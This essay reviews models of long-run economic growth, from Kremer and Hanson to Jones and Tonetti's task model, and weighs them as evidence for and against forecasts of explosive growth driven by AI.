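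Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott built the simplest of these models in *Malthus to Solow* (2002). Their economy has two ways of producing goods, one that needs land and one that needs only labour and capital. Each improves at a steady rate. At first the second method is too unproductive to be profitable. Once it has improved enough, firms adopt it, land no longer limits output, and income per person starts to grow, even though neither method is improving any faster than before. The model's shift away from land resembles Bouscasse and colleagues' finding that land became much less important in England after 1760.

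Oded Galor and David Weil combined the two kinds of theory in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000). In their model, as in Kremer's, a growing population slowly speeds up technological progress. When technology changes fast enough, schooling becomes worthwhile, so parents have fewer children and educate them more. Better-educated people then improve technology even faster, so gradual population growth leads to a fairly sudden acceleration.

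In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), Charles Jones tries to explain both the long stagnation of living standards and their rapid rise within two centuries. Part of his explanation is the same feedback between people and ideas, but in his simulations the largest single influence on the transition was a rise in the share of output that went to inventors, which he attributes to better institutions such as property rights. On this account, the feedback would have pushed towards faster growth even without better institutions, but institutions strongly affected when the transition happened.

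These theories have different implications for forecasts. If growth accelerated smoothly until births fell, a new source of inventors could restart the acceleration. If the Industrial Revolution was instead a switch between growth regimes, a forecaster who predicts another acceleration has to name another limit that a new technology could remove. The forum post *Explosive growth from substitution* proposes that this limit is human labour, which AI would replace as coal and industry replaced land.

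Differences between countries are a difficulty for the smooth theory. China had far more people than Britain, yet in Broadberry and Zhai's estimates China's productivity barely grew for five centuries after the 1120s. Kremer replies that ideas spread between countries, however slowly, so his model applies to the world and not to each country. That is reasonable, but the theory then can't explain why growth took off where it did, and there is only one world on which to test it.

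British records also leave it unclear whether the Industrial Revolution was a sharp break from earlier growth. Broadberry and Zhai describe the rise in income per person in north-western Europe after 1700 as the continuation of a process that began in the fourteenth century. Clark sees a jump in productivity growth within about 50 years of 1800.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson used the idea of a switch to make a forecast. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised several times) treats history as a series of "modes", each with its own constant growth rate. In his preferred version, each mode can take over suddenly or gradually.

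| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Date it became the larger part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The curve misses the data by 1.7% on average. A smooth curve of Kremer's simple kind misses by 10% and becomes infinite in 2004.

Hanson then assumed that the next mode would speed growth up by as much as an earlier one had. Output doubled 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and the same speedup would cut the industrial doubling time from 6.3 years to 1.3 weeks. Industry was 144 times as fast as farming, which would give a doubling time of 2.3 weeks. He thought such a change could come within a century.

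We should be suspicious of a forecast this precise, and Hanson's own alternatives show how little the data support it. He also fitted a simpler curve that adds four modes together, with an average error of 1.8%. With that curve, the next doubling time could be anywhere from about 18 days to four years. Doubling every four years means growth of about 19% a year, which is explosive but far slower than doubling every fortnight. The forecast also changed between versions. When Hanson announced the work in June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a doubling time of between a month and four years.

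We can now check part of his preferred curve. In 2020, when industry was due to overtake farming, the curve rises at about 5.5% a year, the average of the two modes' rates. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Growth in the first two decades after the forecast was therefore slower than the curve, which is consistent with a fall in population growth.

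Hanson suggests that a new growth mode should exist inside the old economy, growing at its own fast pace, long before it is large enough to affect total output. This doesn't depend on his exact figures. His example is science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He adds that almost all fast-growing activities slow down as the size of the whole economy begins to limit them, so a booming industry is weak evidence that a new mode has arrived.

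### Roodman's fitted curve

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which Open Philanthropy published in June 2020, argues for smooth acceleration. Earlier curves did not properly account for chance, so nobody could tell whether a plague or a boom was a normal deviation or a sign that the curve was wrong. In Roodman's model, growth depends on the size of the economy, and random shocks push it up or down. He could therefore calculate how likely the observed output at each date was, given everything before it.

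By this test the Industrial Revolution was only moderately surprising, with growth faster than the middle of the range that earlier history implied. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reaches a similar result with what it calls a very crude analysis. On a plot of the size of the world economy against its doubling time, the Industrial Revolution lies almost exactly on the earlier trend.

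Half of the paths in Roodman's model reach infinite output by 2047 when projected forward from 2019. Roodman knows this can't happen. He thinks people should still take the result as a reason to imagine very different futures, because a curve that fits the past well gives no support to the assumption that growth will stay at its current rate.

The projection fits the recent past poorly. The model predicts that larger economies grow faster, so growth since the 1970s is unusually slow by its standards. Twelve thousand years of acceleration outweigh the last fifty years in the fit, even though birth rates fell during those fifty years. If Kremer's explanation of the slowdown is right, the projection to 2047 assumes the return of a feedback that has stopped working.

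### What the ancient figures rest on

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel objects that nobody knows the early growth rates well enough to choose between the curves. He reports that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The newer archaeological data he examined mostly don't show a steady acceleration. He concludes that growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that a one-off change explains the rise at least as well as a trend of acceleration dating back to the first farmers.

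Small errors in population estimates can determine whether growth appears to accelerate. Kremer's figures are 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, which imply that annual growth rose from 0.037% before AD 1 to 0.061% afterwards. If the true population in AD 1 was one and a half times as large, growth instead slowed from 0.042% to 0.034%.

Several of the models also share the same data. Jones took his population series from Kremer, and Hanson's world output series comes from DeLong (1998), who also started from Kremer's population figures. Hanson (2000) explains that DeLong estimated income in early centuries from population growth, using a relationship observed between about 1850 and 1950. For most of history, the "output" in these curves is therefore derived from population, which makes the agreement of several models much less impressive than it looks.

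Kremer had considered a milder version of this worry. He noted that random errors should hide the pattern, because an undercount at one date would make a small population appear to be followed by fast growth. He also thought the scholars who compiled the figures had expected population to jump after great inventions and then level off, which is not the pattern he found. Neither point helps if the early figures are mostly guesses.

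Garfinkel also objects to the model itself. Estimating one of its main parameters from more recent data can remove the runaway growth, and his reading on the history of farming suggests that Kremer gives innovation too large a role in growth before industrialization.

A reviewer of Garfinkel's draft defended smooth acceleration, arguing that growth has sped up gradually since 1500, the period with the best data. A curve made of three constant growth rates fits that period badly, even though its extra adjustable parameters should help it fit better than a simple curve. The reviewer also argued that, on the accelerating view, the period Garfinkel examined most closely holds only about a third of the evidence, because the few centuries since 1500 count for roughly as much as the ten thousand years or so before them.

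The reviewer is right that the recent record shows gradual acceleration. But a single switch that reached countries at different dates would also look gradual in the world total, so this record doesn't distinguish between the theories. Roodman, commenting under Garfinkel's essay, added that any curve fits history if its supporter never says how large the errors may be. He also conceded that the data are so bad that mathematics may give little more insight than a verbal argument.

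### Clancy's case against a tenfold rise

A simpler argument relies only on the size of the last acceleration, not on ancient history. Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher on AI and growth, argued on the podcast Hear This Idea (2024) that the Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate of output perhaps tenfold or slightly more, so another tenfold rise, to explosive growth, would have a precedent.

In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, the economist Matt Clancy (2026) accepts that growth in British income per person rose roughly fifteenfold, from about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 to about 1.02% a year between 1850 and 1913. But he thinks this acceleration is a misleading precedent for explosive growth today.

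Clancy's main point is that single years of growth at ten times the old average, which is only 0.7% a year, were already fairly common at the outset of the Industrial Revolution. Today's equivalent is about 20% a year, and single years like that are much rarer. This weakens a common reply to people who doubt forecasts of 20% growth, which is that somebody in the 1700s would have been just as incredulous about modern growth, and just as wrong. On Clancy's evidence, people in the 1700s would have known modern growth rates from single good years.

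Clancy then measures the change in standard deviations of yearly growth, which measure how far growth in a typical year is from the average. A shift of the same number of standard deviations today would raise growth in the richest economies to about 2.8% a year. If those economies now grow at about 2%, that would be a considerable gain of 0.8 percentage points, but forecasts of 20% growth imply a gain of about 18 points.

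### Whether yearly variation is the right yardstick

Clancy is right to distrust the multiple by which growth rose, because earlier growth was so close to zero that a small change in its estimate changes the multiple a lot. Broadberry puts British growth at 0.13% a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48% from 1700 to 1870, less than a fourfold rise. If Clark is right that England was no richer in 1800 than in the Middle Ages, there was no earlier growth to multiply. The multiple can therefore be four, fifteen or undefined, depending on the dates and the historian, and a forecast should not rest on it.

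Yearly variation is a problem too, because before industry it came mostly from the weather. When a normal harvest followed a poor one, output grew fast even though nobody had become more productive. Some of the measured variation must also be error, since historians reconstructed the yearly figures from patchy records.

If harvests typically moved income 4% above or below its trend, growth from one year to the next would have had a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points, and nearly half of all years would have beaten 0.7%. Over fifty years, the ups and downs cancel out, and only the first and last harvests affect the average. The standard deviation of average growth over fifty years would have been about 0.11 points. Britain's rise of 0.95 points is a sixth of a standard deviation on the yearly measure and more than eight on the fifty-year measure. Growth of 1% would therefore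 have been ordinary for a single year in 1700 but almost unheard of as a fifty-year average.

How much the forecast changes depends on whether economies recover fully from modern recessions. Suppose that rich countries' yearly growth has a standard deviation of 2 points. If their economies always recover fully, as they did after bad harvests, both measures give about 2.3% a year. If recessions and booms have permanent effects, fifty-year averages vary more than they would with temporary shocks like bad harvests, and an equal shift on that measure takes growth to about 4.4%. The truth is probably somewhere between. Clancy's 2.8% is therefore a low estimate if the aim is to match a lasting change, but even 4.4% is far below 20%.

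Volatility also fell during the period. Broadberry emphasises that Britain pulled ahead mostly because its economy seldom shrank. Clancy measures the shift against the size of economic swings, but part of the shift was a reduction in those swings. The same shift would therefore look larger if measured against the swings of later, calmer decades.

None of these measures gives a reason to expect the next shift to be the same size as the last. The spread of medieval harvests has no known connection with how much faster AI might make research or production. Clancy's calculation is a good reply to people who cite the Industrial Revolution as proof that 20% growth is nothing new, but both it and the tenfold multiple it replaces work less well as forecasts.

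Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest first asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate that implies. At 2.8% a year they would be about 50% richer, at 4.7% twice as rich, and at 20% more than fifteen times as rich. In Britain, income per person rose by 90% in the 63 years from 1850 to 1913. Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline and growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, though they believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. They base these estimates on how much of the economy AI can automate and how soon, which cannot be worked out from a curve fitted to past output.

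## Growth models of AI fitted to past automation

Economists often estimate how much AI could add to output with a task model, which treats production as a list of tasks that either people or machines can do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted such a model to the American economy since 1950 and then used it to project future growth. They call their numbers preliminary and have revised them more than once.

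### When a machine takes over a task

The model has two main lines:

Y = Z × [Σ aᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Yᵢ = kᵢ × Kᵢ + hᵢ × Lᵢ

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the quantity of task i, and aᵢ is that task's weight. Z covers every other influence on productivity. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In the second line, each unit of capital K produces kᵢ units of task i, and each unit of labour L produces hᵢ units.

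A firm gives a task to machines when they do at least as much of it per dollar as workers do:

kᵢ / r ≥ hᵢ / w

Here r is the cost of renting a unit of capital and w is the wage. Suppose a machine that rents for $30 an hour checks 60 invoices, and a worker who earns $20 an hour checks 30. The machine checks 2 invoices per dollar and the worker 1.5, so the firm automates the task. Allen made the same kind of calculation for the spinning jenny.

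If machines improve gradually, firms automate a task as soon as a machine can do it at the same cost as a worker, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because the machine usually keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Steam followed this pattern in Lancashire, where engines were barely worth buying in 1830 and became much cheaper to run after that.

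### What unlimited output of some tasks would add

Jones and Tonetti assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.3. When σ is below 1, a shortage of one task limits total output, however much of the others the economy produces. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. Kremer built an earlier theory on the same idea and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026).

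The arithmetic is easiest when σ is 0.5. Leaving out Z, the first line then becomes

1/Y = Σ aᵢ / Yᵢ

Each task adds a term to 1/Y, much as each stage of a job adds to the time it takes. In a competitive economy, a group of tasks earns a share of national income, s, equal to its share of this sum. If AI makes the output of those tasks unlimited, their terms fall to zero and the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old value. Total output therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Tasks that earn 2% of income would add about 2%, and tasks that earn 60% would make output 2.5 times as large. For other values of σ below 1, the factor is

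(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows how many times larger output would become.

| Tasks with unlimited output | Share of income | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything workers do | 60% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 15.6 |

Software would add so little because Americans spend only about 2% of national income on it. The calculation covers only the tasks that software does now. If free software also took over the work of accountants, the share would have to include their pay too.

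In the bottom row, the amount of other capital is fixed. If all of workers' tasks were done at no cost, buildings and machines would limit output, but people could build more of them, so output could keep rising beyond 2.5 times. If even a few tasks still needed human labour, adding buildings and machines would raise output much less.

If AI made all the tasks workers do free over fifteen years, annual growth would rise by about 2.7 percentage points with σ at 0.3, 6.3 points with σ at 0.5 and 20 points with σ at 0.75. People who agree about what AI will be able to do but assume different values of σ can therefore disagree about whether growth will be explosive.

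Jones and Tonetti base their value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, on studies of how easily firms substitute between labour and capital. One review of many studies puts the elasticity between labour and capital at about 0.3 on average, while two recent papers put it between 0.4 and 0.7. It should be higher than σ, because it also reflects firms moving tasks from workers to machines. The share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, that share should have risen. Its fall is good evidence that σ is below 1, but doesn't show whether σ is nearer 0.3 or 0.5.

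The evidence from past automation is about machines that could do only certain tasks. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had to work with in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. Growth depends more on whether AI can make such decisions than on how fast it calculates.

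Jones adds that weak links may speed up AI's risks even as they slow its benefits, because damage to one link can be very harmful. In the formula with σ at 0.5, unlimited output of tasks that account for 2% of income raises total output by 2%, but an attack that cut those tasks' output by 90% would lower total output by about 15%.

### What the model finds in American data

If machines improve faster than workers, the model splits the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

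TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

The baseline is how much better people get at their tasks, plus any change in Z. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti start with labour-augmenting productivity, which is output per worker adjusted for labour's share of income. This productivity has grown 2.3% a year in American private business since 1950. Automation contributed to that growth because workers concentrate on fewer tasks as machines take over the rest. Machines took over about 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year, which added 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percentage points. That leaves a baseline of about −0.1% a year.

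TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's average share of income was 0.35, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. The gap was at least 3 points in every industry studied, and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing. The official figures already remove the effect of more schooling, so modern workers can still be more capable than their grandparents were.

Jones and Tonetti then ask how much productivity would have grown if firms had never automated any task that people still did in 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks already automated, but those tasks would have become cheaper and mattered less. By 2023 capital's share of income would have been almost zero instead of 42%, and TFP growth since 1950 would have been 87% lower. The calculation assumes that machines would have improved just as fast, though inventors would presumably have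 put their effort elsewhere.

The 87% depends heavily on the estimated pace of automation, which is the weakest part of the evidence because nobody has a record of which tasks machines did in each decade. Jones and Tonetti asked an OpenAI research tool to list about 150 tasks for each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one over time. For private business, its answers imply that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true pace of automation was half as fast, the lowest gap consistent with the data falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Even if the tool was right, the lost share of growth could be as low as 57% with a σ of 0.1. Their method also assumes that firms automate the most labour-intensive tasks first, which is plausible because machines tend to be good at what people find hard.

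The estimates have also changed between versions. In February, Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) quoted an abstract that put the gap at 5 points or more. The same month, Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarised the finding as automation causing around half of past growth. These estimates are less secure than the qualitative result that machines would have added much less if firms had not kept finding new tasks for them.

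### Running the model forward

Jones and Tonetti add research to their model to simulate the future. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output goes to more research. Because research uses the same mix of tasks as everything else, automating production also automates research.

They run this model with machines improving at two speeds. If machines improve as they have across private business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than under constant 2% growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes shortly before 2060. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones raised these figures slightly for the historical trend and more for the fast case, where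 growth now reaches 13% around 2040.

Growth explodes only if machines eventually take over every task. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. If automation follows its historical trend, growth looks the same in both cases for about 75 years, so economists could not use decades of growth statistics to tell which case they were in.

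The fast case starts around 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice what the United States actually achieved. If the computer industry's pace spreads only from now on, the explosion would therefore come some years later than 2060. In the slow case, the data imply that Z has been falling by 0.6% a year, and Jones and Tonetti assume that this decline gradually stops. That change could eventually add at least 0.6 percentage points to growth, more than the whole increase to 2075, so some of the reported acceleration may not come from automation.

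The model is least informative about the very long run, because small changes in the strength of its feedback greatly change eventual growth. Jones and Tonetti summarise that strength in one number. Growth settles at a steady rate if the number is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. For the historical trend it is 0.95. With population growing by 1% a year, that implies eventual growth of 0.95 × 1% / (1 − 0.95), or 19% a year. A value of 0.90 would imply 9%. If σ is 0.5 instead of 0.3, their approximate formula gives about 1.3, and growth explodes even on the historical trend.

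### Forecasts for the next ten years

A simpler calculation is enough for the near future, when AI will do only some tasks. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of tasks AI could affect (say, 20%), the fraction of those where using it would be profitable within ten years (a quarter), the fraction of labour cost it saves on each (25%), and labour's share of the cost (57%). With these values, the total gain is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.57, or about 0.7% over the decade.

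That is close to Acemoglu's result, which *Contra Acemoglu on AI* gives as about 0.06% a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other inputs into the same formula and get about 0.7% a year, roughly ten times as much. Raising the inputs in the example above to 40% of tasks, three quarters of them profitable, and a 40% saving would produce their answer.

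The time savings used in these growth models go out of date quickly as AI improves. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments in which consultants, data analysts and managers worked with AI models of different strengths. Each year of progress in the models cut task time by another 8%. Putting those savings into Acemoglu's formula, and assuming that AI is always cheap enough to use, gives a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, or 1.8% a year. That would nearly double American growth, but it assumes that firms use AI on all the affected tasks within the decade. Firms adopted steam, electricity and computers much more slowly.

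*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several forecasts of what AI will add to GDP. Acemoglu estimates about 1.25% over ten years, which is higher than his productivity figure because firms would also invest more. Goldman Sachs expects 7% over ten years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, suggests growth of 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Acemoglu's formula could not produce Aschenbrenner's figure with any inputs, because it leaves out new ideas and extra AI workers, which forecasts of explosive growth rely on.

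### The argument for explosive growth

In Kremer's account, growth accelerated because extra output supported more people, and so more inventors, until birth rates fell. Tom Davidson (2021) and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) argued that AI could restart this process. If AI systems could do everything people do, including research, extra output could be used to build more AI workers and inventors, whose number would not depend on births.

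Under Jones and Tonetti's starting values, full automation alone would not raise growth to 20% a year. They assume that the economy invests 20% of output, that its capital is worth 2.5 years of output and that 5% of this capital wears out each year. If machines did everything, accumulating them would raise output by 20% / 2.5 − 5%, or 3% a year. For output to grow by 20% a year at the same rate of investment, each dollar of capital would have to produce about three times as much. That would take about twelve years if machines improved by 10% a year. A country could reach 20% growth sooner by investing much more than a fifth of its income.

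Growth is harder to predict while some tasks still need people. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews the competing models. In most, including Jones and Tonetti's, the tasks that are hard to improve hold growth down. Davidson and colleagues (2026) built a model in which ideas in one field help research in others, and found that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. They therefore disagree with Jones and Tonetti partly about how fast automation advances.

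Critics of Jones and Tonetti argue that AI will automate tasks faster than past machines did. At the historical pace, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which would halve what people still do in about 41 years. At the pace of computer manufacturing, it would take about 17. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that both paces are too slow, because AI became able to learn many kinds of tasks about a decade ago and the data on past automation end between 2017 and 2023. The blogger expects robots as capable as a typical worker by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Energy would then be a more important weak link than labour.

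The criticism of the data is fair, since a model fitted to single-purpose machines can't capture a change in the kind of machine. The evidence for robots by 2030 is weaker, because the blogger relies mostly on AI's fast progress at cognitive work and expects the same in physical work. Jones and Tonetti think that for decades people will keep tasks such as rewiring a renovated building and looking after a confused patient at night. Jones also notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 race for them in the American desert.

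Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that one stock of ideas improves every task in Jones and Tonetti's model, while real inventors would concentrate on whichever task was holding output back. That would weaken the bottlenecks, and simplicity seems to be the only reason to leave it out of the model. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, which firms could accumulate through investment. This would change less than it seems to, because the model's machines already accumulate and replace people completely at a task. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that the model reserves for people.

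### AI systems as researchers

The model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes one with two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency lets the same computers run more automated researchers, while greater capability lets them do more kinds of research work. Without efficiency gains, the number of researchers stays fixed, so efficiency matters for the same reason that population did in Kremer's theory. The loop sustains itself only if doubling research effort at least doubles both efficiency and capability. If it yields less, each round of progress adds less research effort than the next round requires, and growth slows. Growth also slows if people must do some of the research and their share of it shrinks too slowly.

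*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other possible bottlenecks, including training data and the computing power that labs spend on experiments. If AI models could think of a thousand experiments but their lab could run only ten, the extra ideas would help little.

AI could also make new ideas easier to find. Jones and Tonetti assume that each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research. Coey thinks AI may reduce that requirement by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, though the evidence so far is anecdotal. If each doubling required only four times as much research, the feedback number for the historical trend would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for growth to explode eventually.

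### Labour in the role of land

Coal helped to free Britain's output from land, and the sign of this was that rents lagged far behind population and capital after 1760. If AI is to free output from labour in a similar way, some sign should appear in the data. The forum post *Explosive growth from substitution* suggests looking today for a fall in labour's share of income and for an AI industry that grows large while it and its suppliers employ few people.

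According to the post, labour's share has not fallen much in the 2020s, but in Jones and Tonetti's data it fell from 67% of American private business income in 2000 to 58% in 2023, or about 0.4 percentage points a year. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the importance of land in England fell by only about 0.25 points a year between 1760 and 1860. But American productivity grew slowly for most of the period from 2000 to 2023, so a falling labour share alone is a poor sign that explosive growth is near. Faster output growth as the share fell would be a better sign.

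*AI and Scale* (2026) models the spread of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In the model, labour's share falls at first and then rises as AI becomes a poorer substitute for the work that remains. Training a system costs the same however much a firm uses it, so large firms adopt first. The model projects that 23% of American firms, accounting for 60% of employment, will use computer vision by 2035.

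A lower labour share need not mean lower pay, since average pay is labour's share multiplied by output per worker. If the share fell from 60% to 40% while output per worker doubled, average pay would rise by a third. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that, for any given amount of capital per worker, there is a labour share at which wages are highest. Further automation reduces labour's share, which raises wages if the share is above that level and lowers them if it is below.

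The labour used to supply AI is harder to measure, and the post's anonymous author knew of no serious attempt to estimate it. Figures from the consultancy McKinsey, reported by Quartz (2026), allow a rough estimate. Of a projected $6.7 trillion of investment in data centres by 2030, about $600 billion, or 9%, would pay construction workers. Another $4.3 trillion would go to companies that design and make servers, chips and storage. If workers at those companies and their suppliers received 54% of that money, labour's share of income in American computer manufacturing in 2017, labour would receive about 44% of the total investment. Most of the chips come from abroad, where the share may differ. The AI industry may therefore still depend on labour nearly as much as the rest of the economy.

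The comparison with land has another weakness. Rents stayed low in Britain partly because the country imported food, and so used land elsewhere, but the world as a whole can't import labour. The post also concedes that people do far more kinds of work than land did, and that demand may shift towards services such as health care, where people are harder to replace.

### What forecasters expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasts and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists expected major progress in AI but economic growth close to today's rate. Asked to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, they forecast growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 (compared with 2.4% in 2025), about 10 million fewer jobs, and 80% of wealth in the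 hands of the richest tenth, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

The 3.5% forecast is more informative because it is conditional on the technologists being right about AI. Economists who accepted that assumption still expected growth far below explosive rates, so they must believe that weak links strongly limit growth or that adoption will be slow. Their forecast is also well above the growth of a little over 2% that Jones and Tonetti's model gives for 2050 if the historical trend continues.

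People who build AI expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has said that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the same company, advises people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. But Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in the scenario labelled "extreme". AI researchers know more than economists about what the next models will do, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly a hospital or a building firm will reorganise around them.

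In October 2026 the Financial Times surveyed 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States. Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA* reports that 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 countries to see significant economic gains from AI within ten years, and that the survey pointed to no massive job losses. "Significant" gains could still be fairly small. The World Bank expects world productivity to grow by only about 0.8% a year this decade without a major technological change, down from 1.4% in the 2000s, so AI could add half a percentage point a year and do no more than restore the earlier rate.
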